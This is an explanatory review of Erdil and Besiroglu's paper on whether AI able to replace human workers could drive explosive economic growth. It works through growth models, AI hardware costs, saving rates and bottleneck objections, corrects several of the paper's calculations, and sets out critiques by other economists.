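# Erdil and Besiroglu's "Explosive Growth from AI Automation"

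## What the paper asks and the economics it uses

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments for and against the idea that artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Both authors worked at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research institute that studies trends in AI, and Besiroglu also belonged to MIT's FutureTech research group. They dated the paper July 2023, released it as a preprint that September and revised it in July 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, supported the work.

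Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI that can do most or all of the economic tasks humans do, which they call AGI (artificial general intelligence), would cause explosive growth. They conclude that it plausibly would. If such AI arrives, they put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even, and they think high confidence in either direction is a mistake.

In the 2023 version, Erdil and Besiroglu warned readers that the review was perhaps not balanced and that they had grown more partial to the hypothesis. The 2024 version omits this warning but still cautions that several objections are credible though not decisive, and that the forecast stretches growth models well past the conditions in which economists have tested them. The old warning is still useful, since much of the paper consists of judgements about how plausible a parameter value is. Epoch AI's summary for general readers,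 *Explosive Growth from AI*, also shows a slight lean, giving the odds as "about even" near the top and "perhaps slightly better than even" near the end.

### What counts as explosive

Gross world product (GWP) is the world economy's measured output in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive in any year when GWP, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. In ordinary times, that means growth of more than 30%. After a disaster, growth of more than 30% may not be enough. If a war cut GWP by 40% and output then grew by 50% in one year, it would still be at only 90% of its old peak, so the year would not count. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that statistical agencies work under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest countries and, for instance, include new kinds of product in their figures.

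Tom Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same 30% threshold. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 23 years. At 30%, it would double in about 2.6 years and grow nearly fourteenfold in a decade. No large economy has come close to that rate. China, the standard example of rapid catch-up growth, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. In a plain-language post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrated the tenfold speedup with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

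Some arguments about AI concern a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and not a lasting change in the growth rate. Whether a level effect counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. If output rises by a factor F, growth averages at least 30% a year only when the rise takes no longer than

ln F / ln 1.3 years.

To average 30% growth a year, an eightfold rise in output must finish within 7.9 years, a 100-fold rise within 17.6 and a 10,000-fold rise within 35. The time limit grows with the logarithm of the rise, so squaring the rise only doubles the time available. Assuming an enormous rise therefore gives only limited help to a forecaster who is unsure how fast automation will happen. But the formula gives an average, and the definition of explosive growth requires only one year at that rate. An eightfold rise over twenty years averages 11% a year, but it could still include an explosive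 year if much of the gain arrived at once.

### Inputs, ideas and bottlenecks

Growth economists usually begin with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A common one, with the values that Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given combination of inputs. Take two bakeries with identical ovens and equally many bakers. If one of them has a better method and turns out 10% more bread, its TFP is 10% higher. Economists use A as their measure of technology.

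An accumulable input is one whose stock people can increase by investing output. A bakery can spend some of its revenue on another oven, which adds to the economy's capital. It can also hire another baker, but that only moves a worker from other work, and the economy as a whole cannot turn output into more workers. So capital is accumulable, but human labour currently is not. Epoch AI describes labour as probably the only key input that society cannot readily scale up as the economy grows, though it adds that better technology itself takes labour to produce.

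This limits how much investment can raise output. In the equation above, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%, and doubling output through capital alone would take about ten times as much capital. Davidson illustrates this with laptops built a billion at a time. The first billion make many people more productive, but by the tenth billion hardly anyone is left to use them.

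Returns to scale describe how output changes when inputs grow together. Suppose a country builds a second copy of every factory and staffs it with a second copy of the workforce. Output should double, since the new factories can do what the old ones do. Economists call this the replication argument for constant returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu use d for the returns to scale on all accumulable inputs other than ideas, so d = 1 if those inputs include everything the second set of factories needs. If good land were running short and the copies produced slightly less, d might be 0.9, and doubling the inputs would raise output by 87%. With capital as the only accumulable input, the equation gives a d of 0.3. If machines could also do all the work of labour, d would be 0.3 + 0.7, or 1.

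Ideas differ from factories in that two plants can use the same design at the same time without wearing it out. A country that doubles its factories therefore doesn't need to double its inventions. But if it doubles its capital and labour and also doubles A, output rises fourfold. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling every input more than doubles output. Where people can accumulate every input, including ideas, a larger output pays for more inputs, which raise output more than proportionally, so growth can speed up from one round to the next. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

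The remaining concept, complementarity between tasks, can limit growth. Davidson describes making a cheese sandwich in three steps: making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. If machines do the first two steps a thousand times faster but a person still assembles each sandwich by hand, that person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made. Tasks like these are complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling for as long as any essential task stays fixed, however much the others improve.

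Erdil and Besiroglu mostly work with a related number, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements and more negative the tighter the bottleneck. In an economy with two equally important tasks, if one becomes effectively unlimited while the other stays as it was, total output rises 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.7) but only 41% at ρ = −2 (σ of one third).

Agriculture is the historical example. It once made up a large part of all output, so gains in farm productivity raised total output substantially. Machines then made food abundant, but people's demand for it was limited, so its price fell and its share of output shrank. Further gains in farm productivity now barely raise total output. Davidson considers this a plausible reason why extensive automation since 1900 has not raised growth rates, since the tasks that had not been automated came to matter more.

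### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

Growth has not always been steady. In the data series that David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, assembled, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Davidson, rely on the explanation that population was itself accumulable for most of history, because people lived near subsistence and more food meant more surviving children. More people had more ideas, better ideas about farming or hygiene raised output, and the extra output fed still more people.

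Davidson gives a stylised example of how growth can accelerate without people becoming any cleverer. In it, every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small population may take 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred. With twice as many people, the next hundred may take 1,000 years, and after the population doubles again, the hundred after that may take 300.

The loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. From then on, additional output made people richer and better educated but did not increase their number. Labour was no longer accumulable, and the returns on capital and technology alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant 2% a year.

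A semi-endogenous growth model explains this constant growth. In such a model, research drives growth, but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. The number of researchers did rise exponentially during the twentieth century, and this produced only constant growth. The long-run growth rate in these models is a multiple of the population growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the multiple at about 1.5 for total output, but they seem to have made an algebra error. Solving their equations with their parameter values gives about 2.4 for total output and 1.4 for output per person. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that an economy that depends on human researchers cannot for long grow much faster than its population, which limits growth to a few per cent a year.

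One piece of evidence for this history comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for about ten thousand years, from Eurasia to Flinders Island off Tasmania. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. There are other possible explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals suited to farming. The ancient output figures are also very uncertain. They are compatible with flat growth from 5000 BCE to 1500 and a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural break of this sort. Roodman's model, which relies on increasing returns, also underestimates how fast growth was around the Industrial Revolution.

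Davidson nonetheless gave a probability of about 75% to the view that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in incomes. Erdil and Besiroglu also find this account persuasive, but give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more. If the old acceleration was driven by a loop in which output supported more people and more people produced more ideas, then AI that can do people's work would restore that loop. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off break, history gives much weaker support for expecting another acceleration, although one or two such breaks in the past don't rule out another.

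### Earlier work on the question

Economists had been including thinking machines in growth models for some time. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson described a simple model in which steady growth "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". In the later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise with computer productivity. Eventually machines do most jobs, and wages can fall. Hanson calculated that growth would rise from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improved.

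Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, gave the main reason to doubt that AI would cause explosive growth. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has been under way for at least two hundred years, and combine this with the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They give conditions under which growth stays balanced even with nearly complete automation. Explosive growth remains possible in their framework, particularly if AI takes over research, but highly capable AI does not by itself guarantee it.

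Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they first circulated in 2020 and revised as recently as September 2025. The outcomes range from a modest acceleration in growth to output that becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians would read the infinite result as a sign that the equation stops applying before that date.

Davidson's report is the closest earlier work, but Erdil and Besiroglu misstate its conclusion. They cite a 30% probability of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but Davidson's figure of about 30% is unconditional. Given AI that can replace human workers, Davidson says only that the probability is above one in three. The conditional probability must be higher than the unconditional one, which allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives, so Davidson is closer to Erdil and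 Besiroglu's even odds than their account suggests. Their additions to Davidson's work are mostly quantitative. For each objection, they try to work out how severe a bottleneck or delay would have to be to keep annual growth below 30%.

### How the authors grade objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and grade each by how likely it is to block explosive growth. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 1–10%, "unlikely" means 10–33% and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%. An objection can be true and still get a low grade. Physical limits to growth certainly exist, for example, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they are very unlikely to take effect soon enough to prevent explosive growth.

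Erdil and Besiroglu rate regulation "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, which still allows a chance of nearly one in three that regulation alone would prevent it. If two objections were independent, the chance that neither would prevent explosive growth would be about 45% if both were at the top of the "unlikely" band and 81% if both were at the bottom. Erdil and Besiroglu don't simply multiply the grades together, because they argue that the objections are correlated: AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others.

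## Three reasons AI labour could make growth explosive

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments that AI able to replace workers would cause explosive growth. AI researchers could revive the old loop in which more output leads to more ideas, which in turn raise output. AI workers could also multiply so quickly that output grows explosively even without new technology. Even if humans keep some tasks, automating the rest could cause a one-time rise in output large enough to push annual growth above 30% while it lasts.

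### The ideas feedback

The model of the loop has two equations. Output is

Y = A · K^d

where K now stands for every input that investment can increase, including AI workers. Technology, A, follows

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

where R is research effort. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort speeds up research at any one time, and it may be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing λ by φ gives r, the returns to research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32 for the US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%.

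Suppose output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same share of it. The accumulable inputs eventually double, which multiplies output by 2^d. Research effort doubles too, which multiplies A by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(r+d). If r + d is greater than 1, a doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, and growth speeds up. If the sum is exactly 1, growth stays steady. If it is less than 1, each increase is proportionally smaller than the last, and growth fades unless something external, such as a rising population, sustains it.

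When capital is the only accumulable input, d is 0.3 and the sum is 0.62. Even that is too high, because it assumes that research effort rises with output, and the number of human researchers can't grow that way. Once investment can also buy labour, d rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if d were lower, as long as it stayed above 0.68.

The condition shows that growth keeps accelerating, but not when it will pass 30%, and the acceleration can be slow. If λ is 1, these equations settle into a path on which the growth rate is proportional to output to the power 0.24, so output must rise about 13,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. An economy that started along this path at 3% growth would need about 124 years to reach 30%, and one that started at 10% would need about 27. The ideas feedback could therefore produce explosive growth by 2100 only if growth started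 at nearly 5% or higher, even if full automation came today.

Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that research being harder than expected would block explosive growth. They admit they have little evidence on this. Current estimates of r could be too high, and r could fall as technology advances. Their paper also uses inconsistent values of r. Its appendix on historical growth takes parameter values from Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira's surveys of the literature, and these imply an r of 1, three times the figure in the main argument. With r at 1, growth would accelerate for any d above zero. Both values of r exceed the threshold when d is 1, but the gap between them shows how uncertain r is.

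Samuel Hammond attacked the argument more broadly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). One of his complaints is that the model assumes its conclusion, because if investment can make more workers, and more workers make more output to invest, explosive growth follows almost automatically. This is fair, and it weakens one of Erdil and Besiroglu's main claims, that many kinds of growth model produce the same result. They do so because they all treat labour as something investment can increase. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, get explosive growth from an extended version of the growth model they teach to undergraduates. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they doubt the model's assumptions, including that firms will invest enough and that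 AI will automate research.

Hammond also objects that growth in such models fades if returns are slightly below 1 and explodes if they are slightly above. But a sum of 1.32 is well above 1. Hammond cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halved every 13 years, but the estimate of 0.32 already takes that decline into account.

The more serious worry is that r will not stay at 0.32. Hammond expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and compares AI workers with Qatar's guest workers, who are so numerous that one more adds very little. The comparison fits d better than r, because Qatar adds workers without adding land and everything else in proportion. Still, the figure of 0.32 is for an economy that does far less research than an automated one would, and modest shortfalls in both d and r could stop the acceleration. The threshold of 0.68 for d holds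 only while r stays at 0.32. If d were 0.85, a fall in r to 0.15 would be enough to stop growth from accelerating.

Hammond's remaining point is that increasing returns in one industry may not add up to increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that puts its revenue into better methods may get increasing returns, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not improve hamburgers. If the number of products grows along with the economy, research spreads more thinly and the feedback weakens. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for r already reflects any such thinning in the past, because it relates productivity in the whole US economy to research in the whole economy. The objection would be strong against an r measured in one industry. Hammond could still be right that an automated economy would spread its research more thinly than today's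 does. He forecasts a speedup that could be dramatic but would not sustain growth of 30%.

### A workforce that multiplies

Part of the reason Erdil and Besiroglu worry so little about research is that they think growth could become explosive without any. Suppose that technology stands still, so that A is constant, and output is

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

as before, except that L now counts AI workers as well as humans and investment can buy more AI workers at c dollars each. The economy invests a share s of its output. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. The two stocks then settle into those same proportions, output grows in step with them, and if nothing wears out, the growth rate is

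g = 0.54 · A · s / c^0.7

where 0.54 is 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3. To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use the US economy of 2019, in which 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion. That makes A about 2,340 and g about 1,260 · s / c^0.7. Requiring g to be at least 0.3 and solving for c gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000, so s^(10/7) must be at least 0.1, which requires a saving rate s of at least about 0.2. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

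The $15,000 is the cost of hardware that can do as much computation as a human brain. The best guess of Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy is that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second (a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation), or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu divide this by 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year, their figure for 2023 hardware. If the brain instead performs 10^16 FLOP per second, which they treat as a higher-end estimate, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices.

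Erdil and Besiroglu also seem to have made a mistake with units. Their hardware figure assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy and runs for three years, which gives about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over the full three years. The model needs the price of acquiring an AI worker, but $15,000 is closer to the yearly cost of running one. A brain's worth of computing takes about five-eighths of an H100, which costs $19,000 for the chip alone or $38,000 with three years of energy. At those prices, the saving rate needed is 0.23 to 0.38.

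Hardware that lasts three years also conflicts with the assumption that depreciation is negligible. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge in a footnote that depreciation of about 30% a year would double the required saving rate to 0.4, but they start from the $15,000 figure. The table shows the saving rate required for 30% growth in the model under different assumptions. The rows with a three-year life assume that AI hardware loses a third of its value each year and other capital loses 5%.

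| Assumptions | Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | $15,000 | 0.20 |
| Corrected units | $19,000–38,000 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Corrected units, three-year life | $19,000–38,000 | 0.4–0.7 |
| The same, with costs 60% lower | $7,500–15,000 | 0.22–0.35 |
| Brain at 10^16 FLOP per second | $150,000 | 1.0 |
| A $19,000 computer and a $100,000 robot | $119,000 | 0.85 |

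The row with costs 60% lower is a projection to late 2026. It assumes that the price of a given amount of computing halves every 2.5 years, the trend Erdil and Besiroglu cite, and that energy costs fall at the same rate. Heavy demand for AI chips could keep prices above the trend, an effect they leave out of their calculation. But before depreciation, each halving of c multiplies growth by 1.6, so continued price falls would make growth accelerate even if nothing else improved. Software that needs less computing than a brain would have the same effect. The corrections therefore weaken the argument more at 2023 prices than for AI that arrives in the 2030s.

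The cost of robots could matter more than the cost of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of c, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, no realistic saving rate would produce 30% growth. But many jobs need no robot, and mass production could make robots much cheaper.

Investment also takes time to turn into working factories and data centres. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay in an appendix. The resulting loss of growth matters near the threshold, although they call it minor in the main text. In the appendix's equations, each year of average delay raises the saving rate needed for 30% growth by about 30% of its original value, so a three-year delay raises a required rate of 0.20 to 0.38. Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are most likely.

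Another criticism is that, without new technology, it may be hard to produce so much more that people would value. When a human population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same things. AI workers are not consumers in this model, so the extra output must go to the same number of humans. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that raising everyone in a country to the standard of living of its richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, using only kinds of goods and services that already exist.

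### Would people save enough?

Growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate s, so automation's effect on saving matters a good deal. Automation could raise saving by moving income to wealthy people, who save more of it, and by making investment more rewarding. It could also lower saving, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Erdil and Besiroglu mention both possibilities and leave s fixed.

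Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has since simulated how saving affects growth. In one simulation, growth reaches 11.7% a year if households choose their saving optimally, but 2.2% on the same path of technology if saving is fixed at 23%, his benchmark for the United States in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). The figures come from an excerpt that appeared in October 2026, apparently from the working paper *Saving for the Machines* (2026). Saving rises mainly because automation increases the share of income that goes to capital. The real return on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation begins.

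A saving rate of 23% would be enough for explosive growth on Erdil and Besiroglu's original numbers, but it produces roughly ordinary growth in this simulation. Even optimal saving leaves growth far below 30%. The simulation doesn't refute their formula, because the growth from a given saving rate depends on how cheaply and completely machines replace labour. But it does show that a saving rate with good historical precedent doesn't guarantee fast growth.

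Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach a more favourable result. In their model, production generates data, which makes automated tasks more productive and allows machines to take over new ones. If capital can also accumulate, the saving rate stays above some positive floor, however low, and the sectors of the economy are alike, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Under these conditions, the saving rate affects when growth explodes but not whether it does, though a very low rate could put the explosion far in the future.

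The source of the saving may matter as well as the amount. Workers save part of their wages, so automation that cuts wages can reduce the savings that fund further automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from capital and AI labour can by itself finance further automation. Before that point, very rapid automation can reduce its own funding. But automation also shifts income towards the owners of AI, which brings breakaway closer, and in their model this can happen even when the latest step of automation slightly reduces output.

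In some models, the capital stock even shrinks. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post in Alex Imas's newsletter, describes one by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which wages collapse, the young save less and later generations are worse off. According to the post, the conditions for this are too unrealistic to expect. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), household saving and the capital stock both rise in a case where AI raises productivity a great deal and makes little existing capital obsolete. None of this work gives a firm value for s. Erdil and Besiroglu reasonably ask what saving rate would be enough, but with the corrected costs that rate is no longer comfortably within the normal range.

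### One large rise in output

The remaining argument doesn't need full automation or a lasting change in growth. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks and combines them according to

Y = A · (average of I_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where I_i is the input devoted to task i, and ρ is negative because the tasks are complements. Before automation, the economy does best to spread its inputs evenly, which gives each task I and makes output A · I. AI then takes over all but a fraction f of the tasks and performs them so cheaply that their inputs are effectively unlimited. With ρ negative, an unlimited input contributes nothing to the average, so only the remaining tasks limit output. All the inputs that used to be spread over the whole economy can now move to those tasks, and each gets I/f. Output becomes

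A · (f · (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A · I · f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

If a tenth of tasks remain and ρ is −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold.

Much of the gain comes from moving people out of automated tasks and into the remaining ones. If those people stopped working instead, and the remaining tasks kept only their old inputs, output would rise by f^(1/ρ), which is tenfold in the same example. The other factor of ten comes from putting ten times as many inputs into the tasks that machines can't do. Moving the inputs multiplies the gain by 1/f. Erdil and Besiroglu give both formulas when they discuss people's preference for human-made goods, but for their headline figures they assume that the move is complete and that accountants or drivers who move are as productive as the people already in their new jobs. With no movement at all, the tenfold rise would have to finish within 8.8 years to average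 30% growth, half the time available for a 100-fold rise. Real economies would fall between these two cases, and retraining would take up part of the time available.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that assuming unlimited inputs also makes the gain look larger. In the example, if AI supplies each automated task with ten times its old input, output rises only tenfold even when every worker moves. With a hundred times the old input, it rises about 53-fold. Counting labour alone, a hundredfold increase would take some 16 billion AI workers in the United States, which at $15,000 each would cost twelve times the country's 2019 output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time of writing could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The large level effect therefore depends on the same cheap and plentiful AI workers as the argument about a multiplying workforce,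 and offers little support if that argument fails.

Erdil and Besiroglu also say they know of no good evidence on f, and that if AI workers turn out to be expensive, the share of tasks left to humans might not be small. They add that the rise could spread over so many decades that growth never reaches 30% in any year. The economists Jones and Tonetti find that growth speeds up remarkably slowly in their model, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the level effect the least robust of their arguments and advise caution about relying on it where the others don't hold.

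## Whether scarce inputs and unautomated tasks would hold growth down

An economy with plenty of AI workers could still run short of land or energy. It could also run short of human labor if some work stays with humans because customers want a human or because nobody trusts AI to do it alone.

### Land, energy and capital

Erdil and Besiroglu first use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. They apply a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. This puts the chance of getting through the next order of magnitude without another bottleneck at 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that something new holds growth back before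 it speeds up tenfold. One event is very little evidence, and the result depends on where the count begins. In Roodman's data, growth rose from 0.03% to 3%, which is two orders of magnitude and would lower the 40% to 33%.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a lower figure when they consider particular inputs. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold, which Erdil and Besiroglu round to a hundredfold. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. They argue that output could rise a hundredfold even if it needed land and energy in fixed proportion, and that growth would be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. With a 67-fold rise, automation would have to take about 16 years or less for growth to average at least 30% a year.

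Erdil and Besiroglu give two different figures for humanity's energy use as a share of the sunlight reaching Earth. One is 0.09%, from 4 × 10^13 watts out of 4.4 × 10^16, and the other is 0.01%. The smaller share is correct, since the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. The sunlight figure behind the larger share is a quarter of the true one, probably because they multiplied the average sunlight over the whole globe by the area of the Earth's disc. At the correct share, energy use could in theory grow nearly 10,000-fold, but much less of the sunlight is usable. Solar panels that covered all land and converted a fifth of the light would supply roughly 250 times present consumption. Built-up land is the tighter limit on these numbers, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

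Growth could slow before the economy runs out of room to expand. In the simple production function, d is the share of income that goes to inputs people can increase. For d to fall below the threshold of 0.68, inputs in fixed supply would have to take more than 32% of income. Erdil and Besiroglu think d is well above 0.68, based on existing estimates of returns to scale. They admit elsewhere that such estimates may be a poor guide to an economy that has run into new bottlenecks. If land is a strong complement to everything else, its share of income will rise as it becomes scarcer, just as farming's share fell when food became abundant.

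Factories and power stations also take time to build. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling that peak rate is not far-fetched when AI can help with the building. The comparison favors their argument, because China could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed. Erdil and Besiroglu rate scarce inputs as "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

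Absolute physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation needs, are much further off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physics alone would allow enough computation on Earth for 10^17 simulated workers, about ten million times the present population.

### Work that stays human

Computers play better chess than any human, yet people still pay to watch human champions. They might also want human therapists and teachers, however good the machines become. People might also be kept at work because AI might not reliably do what its users intend, which is the problem of alignment. If a model sometimes invents facts, someone has to check its work wherever facts matter. If people deliberately build AI to be less independent than a human, humans will have to keep making the important decisions.

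Both objections imply a larger f, the share of tasks that AI doesn't take over cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the formula for the level effect also applies to consumers' preferences. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, so a good that becomes abundant and cheap counts for less. If consumers combine goods the way the earlier model combines tasks, measured output rises in proportion to consumers' satisfaction, and the goods that only humans can provide limit both.

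The table shows how far output rises when every automated task has unlimited inputs. The middle columns are Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The last column uses their alternative formula, which assumes that nobody moves from automated work into the remaining tasks.

| Tasks left to humans (f) | ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.7) | ρ = −2 (σ of 1/3) | ρ = −2, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold | 4.5-fold |
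| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an f of 5–10% and a σ of 0.7 realistic for human preferences, which would mean a rise of several thousandfold. They offer no data for f. For σ between tasks, they cite a study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. But that study measures how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. When machines become cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

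Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, therefore treat estimates of σ between capital and labour as an upper limit on σ between tasks. The estimates they cite include 0.3 from a literature survey and 0.4–0.5 from a recent study, and they use 0.3. So the σ of 1/3 that Erdil and Besiroglu call conservative is close to the main assumption of economists who expect slow growth.

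Erdil and Besiroglu treat low values of f and σ inconsistently. In discussing alignment, they say that an f of 25% and a σ of 1/3 could quite plausibly block explosive growth, but in discussing preferences, they call the same values pessimistic and say that growth would still be explosive if the resulting eightfold rise in output took less than a decade. That rise averages at least 30% a year if it takes less than about eight years, but only 23% if it takes ten. If nobody changes jobs, output only doubles, and would have to do so in under three years to average 30%.

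Erdil and Besiroglu rate human preferences "very unlikely" to block explosive growth and alignment "unlikely" to do so. They give preferences the lower rating partly because energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if human tastes held back gross world product (GWP). That may be true and important, but they define explosive growth by GWP, so this is a different question. They also suggest that AI systems might come to own property and spend money, in which case human tastes would no longer set all prices.

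Alignment deserves its higher grade because firms would hold back, even without a law or treaty, if AI systems were unreliable enough to lose them money. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this possibility among their open questions. Research could remove that obstacle, though, while a preference for human company might last indefinitely.

### The case for weak links

The economists who expect bottlenecks to matter most point out that computers have improved enormously without making growth any faster. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s and are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and concludes that growth will speed up only when machines have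 taken over the vast majority of them.

Jones and Tonetti turn this into a model and fit it to American data. Production needs a fixed set of tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. Firms switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes later, since machines improve quickly and people slowly. Their accounting equation is

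TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every source of growth other than machines.

In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that the baseline was slightly below zero. Almost all productivity growth therefore came from machines. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. As with farming, the tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that their share of income fell almost to zero.

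The evidence about which tasks machines had taken over is much weaker than the rest. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when each was automated, a step they call heroic. By its answers, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks in an average year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines drove growth.

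A simpler piece of evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology. It rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, even as computing power multiplied. We would expect this if σ is below 1, but we can't infer from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7, and automation would have vastly different consequences at those two values.

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their projections. Research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the March 2026 version, they run this loop under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

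If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever.

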